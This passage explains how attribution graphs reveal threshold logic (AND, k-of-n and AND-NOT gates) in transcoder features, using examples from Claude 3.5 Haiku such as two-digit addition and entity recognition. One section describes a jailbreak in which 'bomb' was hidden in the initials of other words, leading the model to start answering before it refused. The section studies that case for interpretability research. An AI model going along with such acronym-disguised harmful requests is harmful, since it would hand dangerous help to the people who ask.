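A set of inputs is sufficient if the child stays on when all its other inputs are removed. A sufficient set is minimal if also removing any one of its members would turn the child off. When E counts as an input, the example has two minimal sufficient sets, {P1, P2, P3} and {P1, P2, P4, E}. P1 and P2 belong to both because they are necessary parents, and a necessary parent belongs to every sufficient set.

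Researchers who explain classifiers' decisions call the same kind of set a PI-explanation, short for prime-implicant explanation. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) proves that finding one for a linear classifier takes log-linear time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. A transcoder feature acts as a linear classifier of its inputs, since it fires only when a sum exceeds a threshold.

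When all the edges are positive, you can find one minimal sufficient set by starting from the bias and adding edges, largest first, until the sum exceeds the threshold. In the example, the sum goes from −0.3 to 0.9, 1.7 and 2.15, so the method stops at P1, P2 and P3. No smaller set works, because no other two inputs add up to more than P1 and P2.

Finding every minimal sufficient set is much harder. Suppose that five parents each send an edge of 0.5 to a child with no other input and a threshold of 1.2. Two parents supply 1.0 and three supply 1.5, so the child fires when any three of the five are present. This is a 3-of-5 gate. The pre-activation with all five is 2.5 and the margin is 1.3, so step 4 finds no necessary parents, although the child always needs three. In general, $n$ parents with equal edges $A$ form a $k$-of-$n$ gate when

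$$(n-k)A < m \le (n-k+1)A.$$

The child can lose at most $n-k$ of its parents and still fire. An AND gate is the case $k=n$, where it can't lose any, and an OR gate is the case $k=1$.

The 3-of-5 gate has ten minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of three parents. A 10-of-20 gate has 184,756, and a 20-of-40 gate has about 138 billion. When a gate needs half of its parents, the number roughly doubles with each additional parent. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* makes a similar point about whole circuits, where intervening on every combination of components turns circuit discovery into an NP problem. Checking one combination for a single transcoder feature takes only an addition, but a large gate still has too many combinations to check them all.

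A full list is rarely needed. Sorting the edges once gives the smallest number of inputs that can keep the child on and the smallest number whose removal can switch it off. These numbers are $n$ and 1 for an AND gate with $n$ parents and no other input, 1 and $n$ for an OR gate, and 3 and 3 for the 3-of-5 gate.

Another way to limit the search is to test groups of parents with a common meaning. Ameisen and colleagues often combine similar features into a "supernode". In a prompt that begins "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Suppose each sends an edge of 0.3 to a child with a margin of 0.5. No single feature is necessary, but their combined edge is 0.9, so the child depends on the word "digital". Testing the features separately would miss this dependence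 because the transcoder has divided one concept among them.

### Barely active features

The test is most likely to mislead when the margin is small. If the threshold in the worked example is 2.45 instead of 2.0, the margin is 0.05 and all five inputs count as necessary, including the error node. Losing any one of them would switch the child off, but this is because the child is barely active, and it would be a mistake to conclude that it detects a combination of five things. At the same threshold, raising P1's edge from 1.2 to 1.5 would increase the margin to 0.35, and P4 and E would no longer be necessary.

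Such a case is easy to overlook in a JumpReLU transcoder, because the activation is 2.5 at both thresholds. A ReLU child with the same margin would have an activation of only 0.05, so losing it would hardly affect later features. Li's measurements on a pair of ReLU autoencoders are consistent with this. Ablating one feature pushed at least one feature in the next layer across zero in 69 per cent of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5 per cent of the total squared change in activations.

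We can look for this problem by comparing the margin with its typical size. Interpretability researchers already run features over large text collections and sort their activations into quantiles, as Hanna and colleagues describe, so typical activations are often available. For a JumpReLU feature, we first subtract the threshold from both the current and the typical activation, because the current activation can look unremarkable even when the margin is unusually small. The child in the example has an activation of 2.5. If its typical activation is 3.2, then at a threshold of 2.0 the margin is 0.5, which is 42 per cent of the typical 1.2. At a threshold of 2.45, the margin is 0.05, which is only 7 per cent of the typical 0.75.

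A more direct check is to make small changes to the prompt, such as replacing a word with a synonym or altering the punctuation, then recompute the graph and see whether the child still fires and has the same necessary parents. If such edits typically move the pre-activation by 0.1, a margin of 0.05 means little. Li's results suggest that some features will often be this close to switching. In TopK autoencoders, reducing one feature's activation by 10 per cent changed which features were on in the next layer in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

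Rounding can also matter. The command-line version of circuit-tracer that Hanna and colleagues document can load a model in bfloat16, a compact number format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.016) between 2 and 4. This spacing is harmless for a margin of 0.5 but is nearly a third of a margin of 0.05.

The error node's contribution should also be compared with the margin. In the example, E contributes 0.2. At a threshold of 2.0 this is less than the margin, so the child would fire without it. At 2.45 it is four times the margin, so the child fires only because of something the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and the named parents can't fully explain why it is on. Real graphs have many error nodes, and large contributions of opposite sign can cancel, so both the sum and the largest individual contributions need checking. Reconstruction errors are common. Ameisen and colleagues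 report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These checks have no established cut-offs, so it is sensible to report the margin, the typical margin and the error contribution alongside any claim that a set of parents forms a gate.

### What counts as removing a parent

So far, removing a parent has meant setting its activation to zero. This is natural for a sparse feature, which is off on most text, but less so for a token embedding, because no real text contains a token whose embedding is zero.

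An alternative is to give the parent the activation that it has on a contrasting prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes this as interchange ablation, in which the contrasting text differs as little as possible from the original but calls for a different answer. If the parent's activation changes from $a_s$ to $a_s'$ and the weight stays the same, the child loses

$$(a_s - a_s')\,w_{s \to t}$$

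instead of the whole edge, and this is the amount to compare with the margin. Suppose that P2 is half as active on the contrasting prompt. The child then loses 0.4 instead of 0.8, which is less than the margin of 0.5, so P2 is not necessary relative to that prompt. There is no contradiction between the two results. The child needs some input from P2, but it doesn't need the difference between the two prompts.

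### Parents with a shared cause

Like the two-parent condition, the test assumes that removing one parent leaves the others unchanged. But two parents may depend on the same earlier feature or the same word. If one word activates both P3 and P4, removing that word lowers the child's pre-activation by 0.6, which exceeds the margin of 0.5. The word is therefore necessary for the child to fire, even though neither P3 nor P4 is necessary on its own.

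A shared cause can also change the form of the gate. If P3 and P4 are always on or off together, the child can never receive P4 and E without P3. The alternative in brackets disappears, and the condition becomes a plain AND gate, "P1 and P2 and the pair P3–P4", even though every edge and the threshold are the same. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies the corresponding problem for classifiers whose inputs depend on one another. It introduces a type of minimal explanation that accounts for these dependencies, which greatly reduces the number of explanations, although a decision may still have several.

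Parents can also activate one another. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Their per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next. If several of these features are parents of the same child, removing the earliest could weaken or switch off the others, so its full effect on the child could be much larger than its own edge. To estimate this effect, we have to recompute the intermediate features layer by layer, applying their thresholds as we go. The cross-layer transcoder for the same model combines the whole chain into features in layer 1, so the choice of transcoder can affect which individual parents the test marks as necessary.

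### Negative edges

A parent with a negative edge is never necessary, but it can make other parents necessary by reducing the margin. If the worked example with a threshold of 2.0 also had a parent with an edge of −0.4, the pre-activation would be 2.1 and the margin 0.1. P3, P4 and E would then be necessary along with P1 and P2, because their edges are all larger than 0.1.

Negative edges also complicate the search for sufficient sets. If we keep only P1, P2 and P3, the pre-activation is 2.15 and the child fires, but if we also keep the parent with the negative edge, the pre-activation falls to 1.75 and the child does not fire. It is safer to leave negative edges in place, so that a set counts as sufficient only if it can overcome the inhibition present on the prompt. Even then, the result may not hold on another prompt that activates additional inhibiting features.

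### Frozen attention and normalisation

The rule is exact only while the attention patterns and normalisation divisors stay frozen. In the original model, removing a parent can change both, and so change the child's other inputs.

Even a small change of this kind can reverse a close result. Without P3, the child's remaining edges add up to 2.35, and the encoder bias lowers the pre-activation to 2.05, just above the threshold of 2.0. If removing P3 also made the divisor 3 per cent larger, the edges would add up to about 2.28 and the pre-activation would be 1.98, so P3 would be necessary. The result for P2 is much more secure, because the remaining edges add up to 2.0 without it and the divisor would have to shrink by more than 13 per cent to keep the child on. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen divisors may be why their local replacement model predicts the direction of a perturbation's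 effects better than their size. Errors in size matter here because the test compares the pre-activation with a threshold.

A result's reliability therefore depends on both the margin and the gap between the edge and the margin. This gap is 0.7 for P1, 0.3 for P2 and 0.05 for P3. Li derives a bound on the error of such predictions when the rest of the model is free to respond, and the bound grows with the square of the intervention's size. If the gap is larger than the bound, the error can't reverse the prediction of whether the feature stays on. In tests on sparse autoencoders, 59 to 87 per cent of the predictions passed this check with an estimated version of the bound, and none of those was wrong.

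The possible error grows with the size of the intervention, so results for groups of parents are less reliable than results for single parents. When Li ablated several features at once in autoencoders trained for the study, the margin graph's median error rose from 29 per cent of the true change for two features to 46 per cent for sixteen.

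## What graph structure shows and hides, with two-digit addition as the example

The margin test examines one child at a time, so someone first has to choose one worth testing. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The usual sign of a possible AND gate is a child whose parents have different meanings or sit at different token positions.

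Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this pattern when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the Texas features.

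The results would be the same if the "say Austin" feature simply added its inputs and could fire with either one alone. It would still weaken when it lost one of them, and its edges would look the same as those of a feature that needs both.

The model's answer can depend on both routes even when no feature does. Suppose that the Texas features add 2 to the logits of "Austin" and "Houston", and the capital features add 2 to the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento". "Austin" then has 4 and its rivals have 2 each, but if either group of features is removed, "Austin" ties with one of them. Logits have no threshold, so the two contributions are simply added. Ameisen and colleagues show routes meeting at a logit in a real graph, for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote basketball, football and other sports, while Jordan's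 name leads to features that promote basketball and suppress football. Ablating either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a much smaller effect on the other group.

Parents with different meanings are still better candidates for a gate than parents with the same meaning. Texas and capital cities often appear separately in ordinary text, so a feature that needs both has a distinct combination to detect. Several features for the same word are more likely to duplicate one another.

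### Supernodes

"Texas" and "say Austin" in the published diagram are supernodes, which are groups of similar features that Ameisen and colleagues form by hand. They group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, and they generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Supernodes vary in size. In a graph for the acronym "DAG", the supernode for saying a word that starts with D has six features, and the one for A in second place has one.

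Features within a supernode can often replace one another even when the supernodes are jointly necessary. Suppose a JumpReLU child has a threshold of 1.2, no background, and four parents with edges of 0.5 each, two for the word "digital" and two for "analytics". The pre-activation is 2.0 and the margin is 0.8, so the child can lose any one parent and still fire. Losing both parents for either word removes 1.0, which is more than the margin, so the child fires only when both words are present.

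If a single feature with an edge of 1.0 replaces each pair, each of the two remaining features is necessary. A diagram that sums the edges between supernodes would show 1.0 from "digital" and 1.0 from "analytics" in both cases.

The diagram also doesn't show that features within a group can replace each other only to a limited extent. The child is a 3-of-4 gate, so losing one "digital" feature and one "analytics" feature lowers its pre-activation to 1.0 and switches it off, even though both words still have an active feature.

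Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from the parent group $S$ and then average over the features in the child group $T$. With $A'$ for the edges and $f_t$ for the fraction of a child's input that comes from outside its group, the formula is

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}.$$

The averaging can make a supernode look like a gate. For example, a "say Austin" supernode might have two features, one that receives 1.0 from Texas alone and one that receives 1.0 from "say a capital" alone. If both features have the same $f_t$, the supernode receives 0.5 from each source. The diagram then shows both sources feeding into the supernode, even though neither feature receives input from both.

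Groups that mix positive and negative edges cause the opposite problem. If one member sends 0.8 to a child with a margin of 0.5 and another sends −0.6, the total of 0.2 is below the margin, so the group looks unnecessary even though the child can't fire without the first member. *ADAG* (2026), a method for grouping features automatically, addresses the related problem that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. It compares those effects as well as the inputs.

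Some necessary parents are not in any supernode. *ADAG* assigns every feature in the circuit to a group, but the automated pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) leaves many out. Across 100 graphs about state capitals, it grouped an average of 26.8 transcoder features per graph and left 17.8 ungrouped. Ameisen and colleagues often deliberately leave out features they consider "boring" but necessary, such as features for "this is a math problem" in graphs of addition. A child that fires only in mathematical text could have such a feature as a necessary parent, and a reader could not tell this from the simplified diagram.

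*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives an idea of how much a hand-made diagram omits. Its graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 (2B) contains 1,182 features above the chosen cut-off. A human annotator had grouped 21 features into five supernodes, and only 30 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through them. The paper's own pipeline grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, which raised this to 53 per cent.

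### What pruning removes

Pruning shrinks the graph before anyone forms supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm begins by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing it by the total for its child:

$$\tilde{A}_{s \to t} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r \to t}|}.$$

Each child's incoming edges now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along it, and a node's indirect influence on a logit is the total strength of all paths between them. If $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of shares, then the sum over paths of every length is

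$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The algorithm weights multiple logits by their probabilities. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total. It then scores each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying its share by the child's influence, and keeps the top edges that together account for about 98 per cent of the total score.

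Ameisen and colleagues describe these cut-offs as arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph readable, and the same values have become common. Hanna and Ameisen use them, and the circuit-tracer documentation on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists them as defaults. But *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps only 95 per cent for edges, and Birardi and Paulo request their graphs with an edge setting of 85 per cent. An edge missing from one paper's graph might therefore appear in another's.

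A necessary parent can rank low under any of these settings. For example, a JumpReLU child with a threshold of 3.1 might have two parents, with edges of 3.0 and 0.3. The pre-activation is 3.3, a margin of 0.2 over the threshold, so both parents are necessary. But the first contributes 91 per cent of the input and the second only 9 per cent.

Suppose this child is the only input to the only logit, leaving the prompt's tokens aside. The child's influence is then 1.00, the strong parent's is 0.91 and the weak parent's is 0.09. The child and the strong parent together account for 95 per cent of the total, so an 80 per cent cut-off drops the weak parent. The pruned graph shows the child with only the strong parent, whose edge of 3.0 is too small to make the child fire.

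With a threshold of zero, neither parent would be necessary, but the ranking would be the same. Inhibition can reduce the weak parent's share further. If two more parents contribute 2.0 and −2.0, the pre-activation and the margin don't change, but that share drops from 9 to 4 per cent.

Large mismatches between influence and effect seem fairly uncommon. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, compared the relative change in later features with the influence the graph predicted, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, relatively few pairs of features had a low influence but a large effect, as a weak but necessary parent and its child would. These results are reassuring about the graph as a whole, but they don't measure how often pruning removes one of an AND gate's parents.

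The contributions of removed parents sometimes appear in the error nodes. When scoring a pruned graph in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Under this convention, the weak parent's 0.3 would be counted as error. An error contribution larger than the margin of 0.2 is a good reason to go back to the unpruned graph.

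A looser cut-off brings weak parents back, but it makes the graph much larger. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained 55 nodes with a cut-off of 80 per cent, 137 with 90 and 236 with 95. To add fewer nodes, one can choose a few children and restore only the parents whose edges are at least as large as the margin.

### Evidence from many prompts

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" because each one records a single run of the model. If a child feature is active on that run, all the parents it needs are present. Other prompts can show what the child does when one of those parents is missing.

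For an AND gate, we should expect each parent to be nearly always active when the child is active. We should also expect the child to be off in many cases where only one parent is active. Consider again the invented child with edges of 0.9 from Texas and 0.5 from capital cities. Suppose that, in 10,000 token positions, both parents are active at 100, only Texas at 900 and only capital at 400, and that each parent is equally strong whenever it is active. The child's behaviour then depends on its threshold:

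| Threshold | Child active with only Texas | Child active with only capital | Texas active when child is | Capital active when child is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 900 of 900 | 0 of 400 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 900 of 900 | 400 of 400 | 71% | 36% |

Only the AND gate, at a threshold of 1.0, has 100 per cent in both of the last columns. But those columns are useful only if the parents sometimes occur apart. If the text contained just the 100 positions with both parents, every threshold would give 100 per cent for both, and the data couldn't distinguish a gate from two inputs that always occur together.

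Real features rarely give such clean counts. One reason is that transcoders often split a concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a child needs input from any one of several "Texas" features, and which one is active varies by prompt, each will often be inactive when the child fires, so it is better to count the group as active when any member is. Activation strengths also vary, so a parent that is usually too weak to fire the child alone may do so on a prompt where it is unusually strong.

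Birardi and Paulo use several prompts to work out what a feature responds to. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2 (2B) peaks on the word "is", with an activation of 3.6. On five related prompts, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and its strongest activation, about 63, comes just before the word "capital". They conclude that the feature promotes saying "capital", which they could not have established from the Dallas prompt alone. Their prompts are mostly positive variations on the Dallas prompt. They suggest adding near misses, which differ from it in just one respect. A test for an AND gate needs prompts of this kind.

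### Weights based on co-activation

Researchers can also summarise the connection between two features over a whole body of text. The simplest summary is the virtual weight $V_{s \to t}$, the part of the weight between them that passes directly through the residual stream and so stays the same on every prompt. Because millions of features share the residual stream, virtual weights suffer from interference, where two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight that has no effect.

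Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}.$$

The fraction is the parent's average activation, with each token position weighted by how strongly the child fires there. This weighting gives less influence to weak activations, which often have several unrelated meanings. Ranking the connections of a "say a game name" feature by TWERA instead of virtual weight put many more connections that made sense at the top.

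If both parents of the child in the table have an activation of 1 whenever they are active, TWERA is 0.90 for Texas and 0.50 for capital at a threshold of 1.0. At 0.7 it is 0.90 and 0.07, and at 0.3 it is 0.74 and 0.15. A weight that stays close to its full value therefore indicates that the parent is usually active when the child fires. But positions where the child is off add nothing to either expectation, so TWERA doesn't count the cases where one parent is active and the child doesn't fire. If the two parents always occurred together, TWERA would be 0.90 and 0.50 at all three thresholds.

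TWERA also omits everything that travels through attention heads. This is a serious gap for gates, because parents at different token positions can reach a common child only through attention.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that TWERA handles inhibition badly. Suppose a parent has a virtual weight of −2 and always switches the child off when the parent is active. The product $a_t a_s$ is then always zero, so TWERA is zero too, just as it is for an unrelated parent. For a gate of the form "Texas and capital, unless the text is about history", the exception would not appear in TWERA. When they compared virtual weights with co-activation on about 150 million tokens, large negative weights were noticeably less common among features that fired together. They would expect this even without interference, since a strong negative weight may keep the child from firing. Many extremely large positive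 weights also joined features that never fired together, so a lack of co-activation can't distinguish inhibition from interference.

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by studying a small domain where they can test every input, as Ameisen and colleagues did with two-digit addition.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph shows routes of different precision. Low-precision features represent the approximate size of the two numbers and lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In a separate route for the last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature labeled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature activates another for sums ending in 5. The approximate size and the last digit then combine to give 95.

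Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because it resembles one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The feature looks like an AND gate, with one parent for each digit.

To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign, with one number on each axis. These operand plots show a feature's complete behaviour within this domain. A feature for approximate sums appears as a diagonal band, while one that depends on last digits forms a regular grid.

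The operand plot includes cases where only one parent is active, which ordinary text may lack. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Another 1,700 have a 6 but no 9, and 1,700 have a 9 but no 6. An exact "_6 + _9" feature should fire on the 200 and stay off on the 3,400 that have only one of the two digits. Even this pattern would not prove that the parent for 6 is too weak to activate the child on its own. On 36+54, for example, the features for numbers ending in 4 are active and might be inhibiting the child.

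The plots also corrected a mistake. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers had first taken a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. A true "sum = _5" feature would fire on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, including 32+43 and 17+28. What follows a feature tells us about its effect, but features that fire under different conditions can have the same effect. The label "sum = _5" would have hidden that this feature depends on two particular digits.

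Ameisen and colleagues then set each supernode to the negative of its original value, which is a stronger change than removing it. Suppressing either last-digit feature suppressed the "_6 + _9" features and everything after them on that route, including the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The low-precision route was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the low-precision inputs had the reverse effect.

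The model's answers changed too. With the 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The authors therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, as we would expect if the model kept the approximate size of the sum but lost the last digit.

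The lookup features disappear after either suppression, as they would if they were AND gates, but a child that adds its inputs would weaken too. The operand plot is stronger evidence that the feature needs both digits, because it includes sums that contain only one of them. Neither result shows which individual parents are necessary. To determine that, we would still have to compare their edges with the margin.

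Outside plain arithmetic, the same feature can have quite different parents. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and here the final digits to add are 6 and 9. The text doesn't mention 1959, but in the graph, features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 take part in the calculation. Replacing the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A parent that is necessary on "36+59" may therefore be absent here, though the child still seems to need an equivalent input.

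### The parallelogram constraint

Lookup features may seem like a detour, since a single "sum = _5" feature could in principle read both digits directly. Ameisen and colleagues rule this out with the same constraint that keeps a single feature from computing XOR. Suppose that a feature's pre-activation depends on the two numbers only by addition, so that for numbers $x$ and $y$

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c.$$

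Here $u$ is the contribution of the first number, $v$ is the contribution of the second, and $c$ is constant. For any four numbers,

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y),$$

because both sides contain $u(x)$, $u(z)$, $v(y)$ and $v(w)$ once each, plus $2c$.

Subtracting the threshold $\theta$ from all four terms takes $2\theta$ from each side, so the margins satisfy the same equation:

$$m(x, y) + m(z, w) = m(x, w) + m(z, y).$$

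If the feature fires on $x+y$ and on $z+w$, both margins on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive, so the feature must also fire on $x+w$ or $z+y$. Raising the threshold can make a feature more selective, but it can't remove this constraint.

This applies to the "sum = _5" feature, which has to fire for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Whatever its weights and threshold, it must then also wrongly fire for 6 + 8, whose sum ends in 4, or for 7 + 9, whose sum ends in 6. A feature for approximate sums has the same problem. If it fires for 10 + 82 and for 82 + 10, it must also fire for 10 + 10 or 82 + 82. This explains why the low-precision route has lookup features of its own, such as one for a number near 36 plus a number near 60.

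An intermediate layer of lookup features solves the problem. A feature that fires only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 satisfies the constraint, because swapping the second numbers of any two sums that activate it gives two more sums that activate it. This feature can be an ordinary AND gate with two edges of 0.6 and a threshold of 1.0. Ten such gates, one for each ordered pair of digits whose sum ends in 5, can feed a "sum = _5" feature that fires when any of them is active. The weights that Ameisen and colleagues found fit this arrangement, since features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

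The constraint doesn't prove that the intermediate features have to be AND gates. It does prove that at least one of them must depend on both numbers. If each intermediate feature depended on only one number, the final pre-activation would still be a sum of the form $u(x) + v(y) + c$, and the same contradiction would follow. But there are other ways to combine the numbers. Let $s$ be the sum of two digits. The expression

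$$\text{ReLU}(s-4) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-5) + \text{ReLU}(s-6)$$

equals 1 when $s$ is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Its three intermediate features respond to the size of the sum, and a single large digit can activate any of them. Only the operand plots show that the features found in Claude 3.5 Haiku work as a lookup table instead.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the lookup feature "_6 + _9" as responding to the two digits in either order. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, the constraint requires that it also fire for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. A feature that fires for neither 6 + 6 nor 9 + 9 must rely on an earlier step that already combines the numbers, or on something else that isn't additive, which attention could provide. Attention patterns are fixed within one attribution graph, but the constraint compares four prompts, and the patterns and normalisation divisors can change between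 them. The equation is exact only if they stay the same.

The constraint also limits how freely the features in a supernode can replace one another. Suppose a child fires for one "digital" feature plus one "analytics" feature, and also for a second such pair made of different features. It must then also fire for the two "digital" features alone or for the two "analytics" features alone. A child that fires for any such pair can still require both words, but only if the text never activates enough features from one group to fire it without the other group. This can happen when the features in a group respond to different spellings of a word, so that only one of them is active at a time.

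## Features just below threshold and inputs that are missing

An AND gate that lacks one of its inputs does not appear in an attribution graph, because inactive features have no node. For example, the invented Austin feature has a threshold of 1.0, an edge of 0.9 from Texas and an edge of 0.5 from capital cities. On a text that mentions Texas but no capital, its pre-activation is 0.9 and its margin is −0.1. The graph for that text contains the Texas feature but does not show that the Austin feature came within 0.1 of firing.

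The comparison between edge and margin carries over to inactive children. An inactive child falls short of its threshold by $\theta - h_t$, so a missing parent would switch it on if

$$a_s\, w_{s \to t} > \theta - h_t.$$

The missing parent's activation on this prompt is zero, so its edge is zero too. To use the formula, we have to take $a_s$ from other text where the parent is active. If the capital feature usually has an activation of 2 in such text and its weight to the child is 0.25, it would add 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 shortfall.

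We can't infer from a small shortfall which input is missing, or even that the feature is a gate. Many of the millions of inactive features would add 0.1 to the child if they were active, including some that never occur in the same text as the child.

A jailbreak attempt on Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of a missing input. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to answer before it refused. The attribution graphs for the first few words of its response contained features for bombs and for "how to" requests, but didn't show why the features for harmful requests had mostly stayed off. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB", the harmful-request features became active and the model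 could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general raised the chance of a refusal to only 6 per cent.

We would expect this if the harmful-request features need both a bomb and a request to make one. But the evidence is indirect. To get a refusal, the researchers had to set the "make a bomb" feature to ten times the activation it reached later in the response and let the attention patterns change. The missing step may therefore be in attention rather than in any feature's threshold.

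### AND-NOT gates

A feature can also stay off because of an input that is present. An AND-NOT gate fires when an exciting parent is active and an inhibiting parent is not. If the exciting edge is $A_E$ and the inhibiting edge is $A_I$, which is negative, the conditions are

$$b \le \theta, \qquad b + A_E > \theta, \qquad b + A_E + A_I \le \theta.$$

Let $m_0$ be the child's margin when only the exciting parent is active. The conditions reduce to $A_E \ge m_0$ and $|A_I| \ge m_0$. As in an AND gate, both edges must be at least as large as the margin, but here the inhibiting edge is measured by its absolute value.

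Suppose that a JumpReLU child has a threshold of 1.0 and no background, with edges of 1.4 and −0.9:

| Exciting parent | Inhibiting parent | Pre-activation | Activation | Nodes in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1.4 | 1.4 | exciting parent, child |
| on | on | 0.5 | 0 | both parents |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | none |
| off | on | −0.9 | 0 | inhibiting parent |

No row has a node for both the inhibiting parent and the child, so a standard attribution graph shows no edge between them there. The edge can appear only when the inhibition is too weak to switch the child off. For example, if the inhibiting parent is a third as active, its edge is −0.3 and the child's pre-activation is 1.1. The child then fires, and the graph shows a modest negative edge that didn't affect whether it fired.

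Several weak inhibitors can together switch off a child feature that none of them could switch off alone. For example, two edges of −0.3 lower the pre-activation to 0.8 and switch the child off, but either edge alone would leave it on.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate "can't answer" features by default. Features for known entities, or for questions with known answers, suppress these "can't answer" features. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features suppress them and the model answers. With the invented name "Michael Batkin", this inhibition is missing and the model outputs an apology.

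On the Jordan prompt, some of the "can't answer" features were inactive, while others were active but weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Only the inactive ones behaved like the gate in the table. Promoting the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, which supports the general account. But activating the features for unknown names on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, and the interventions that worked had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The connections identified so far are probably only part of the mechanism.

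The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. When the researchers inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. To explain the false answer, we therefore need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off or fired too weakly.

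*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that models check whether they recognise a name. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete. Steering a chat model along these directions could make it invent facts about unknown entities or refuse questions about known ones. The directions for unknown entities also suppressed the attention of heads that retrieve facts about the entity. An attribution graph with frozen attention can't represent this inhibition, even if it includes every inactive feature.

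### Contrasting prompts and single ablations

Anyone who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Its incoming edges come from the same backward pass as those of an active feature, and likewise sum to its pre-activation. Choosing which features to add is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features, and that choosing them by hypothesis gives up one of the method's main benefits, the ability to explore without a hypothesis.

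To study the entity circuit, they compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This narrows the search to features shown to fire in a similar context. They expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

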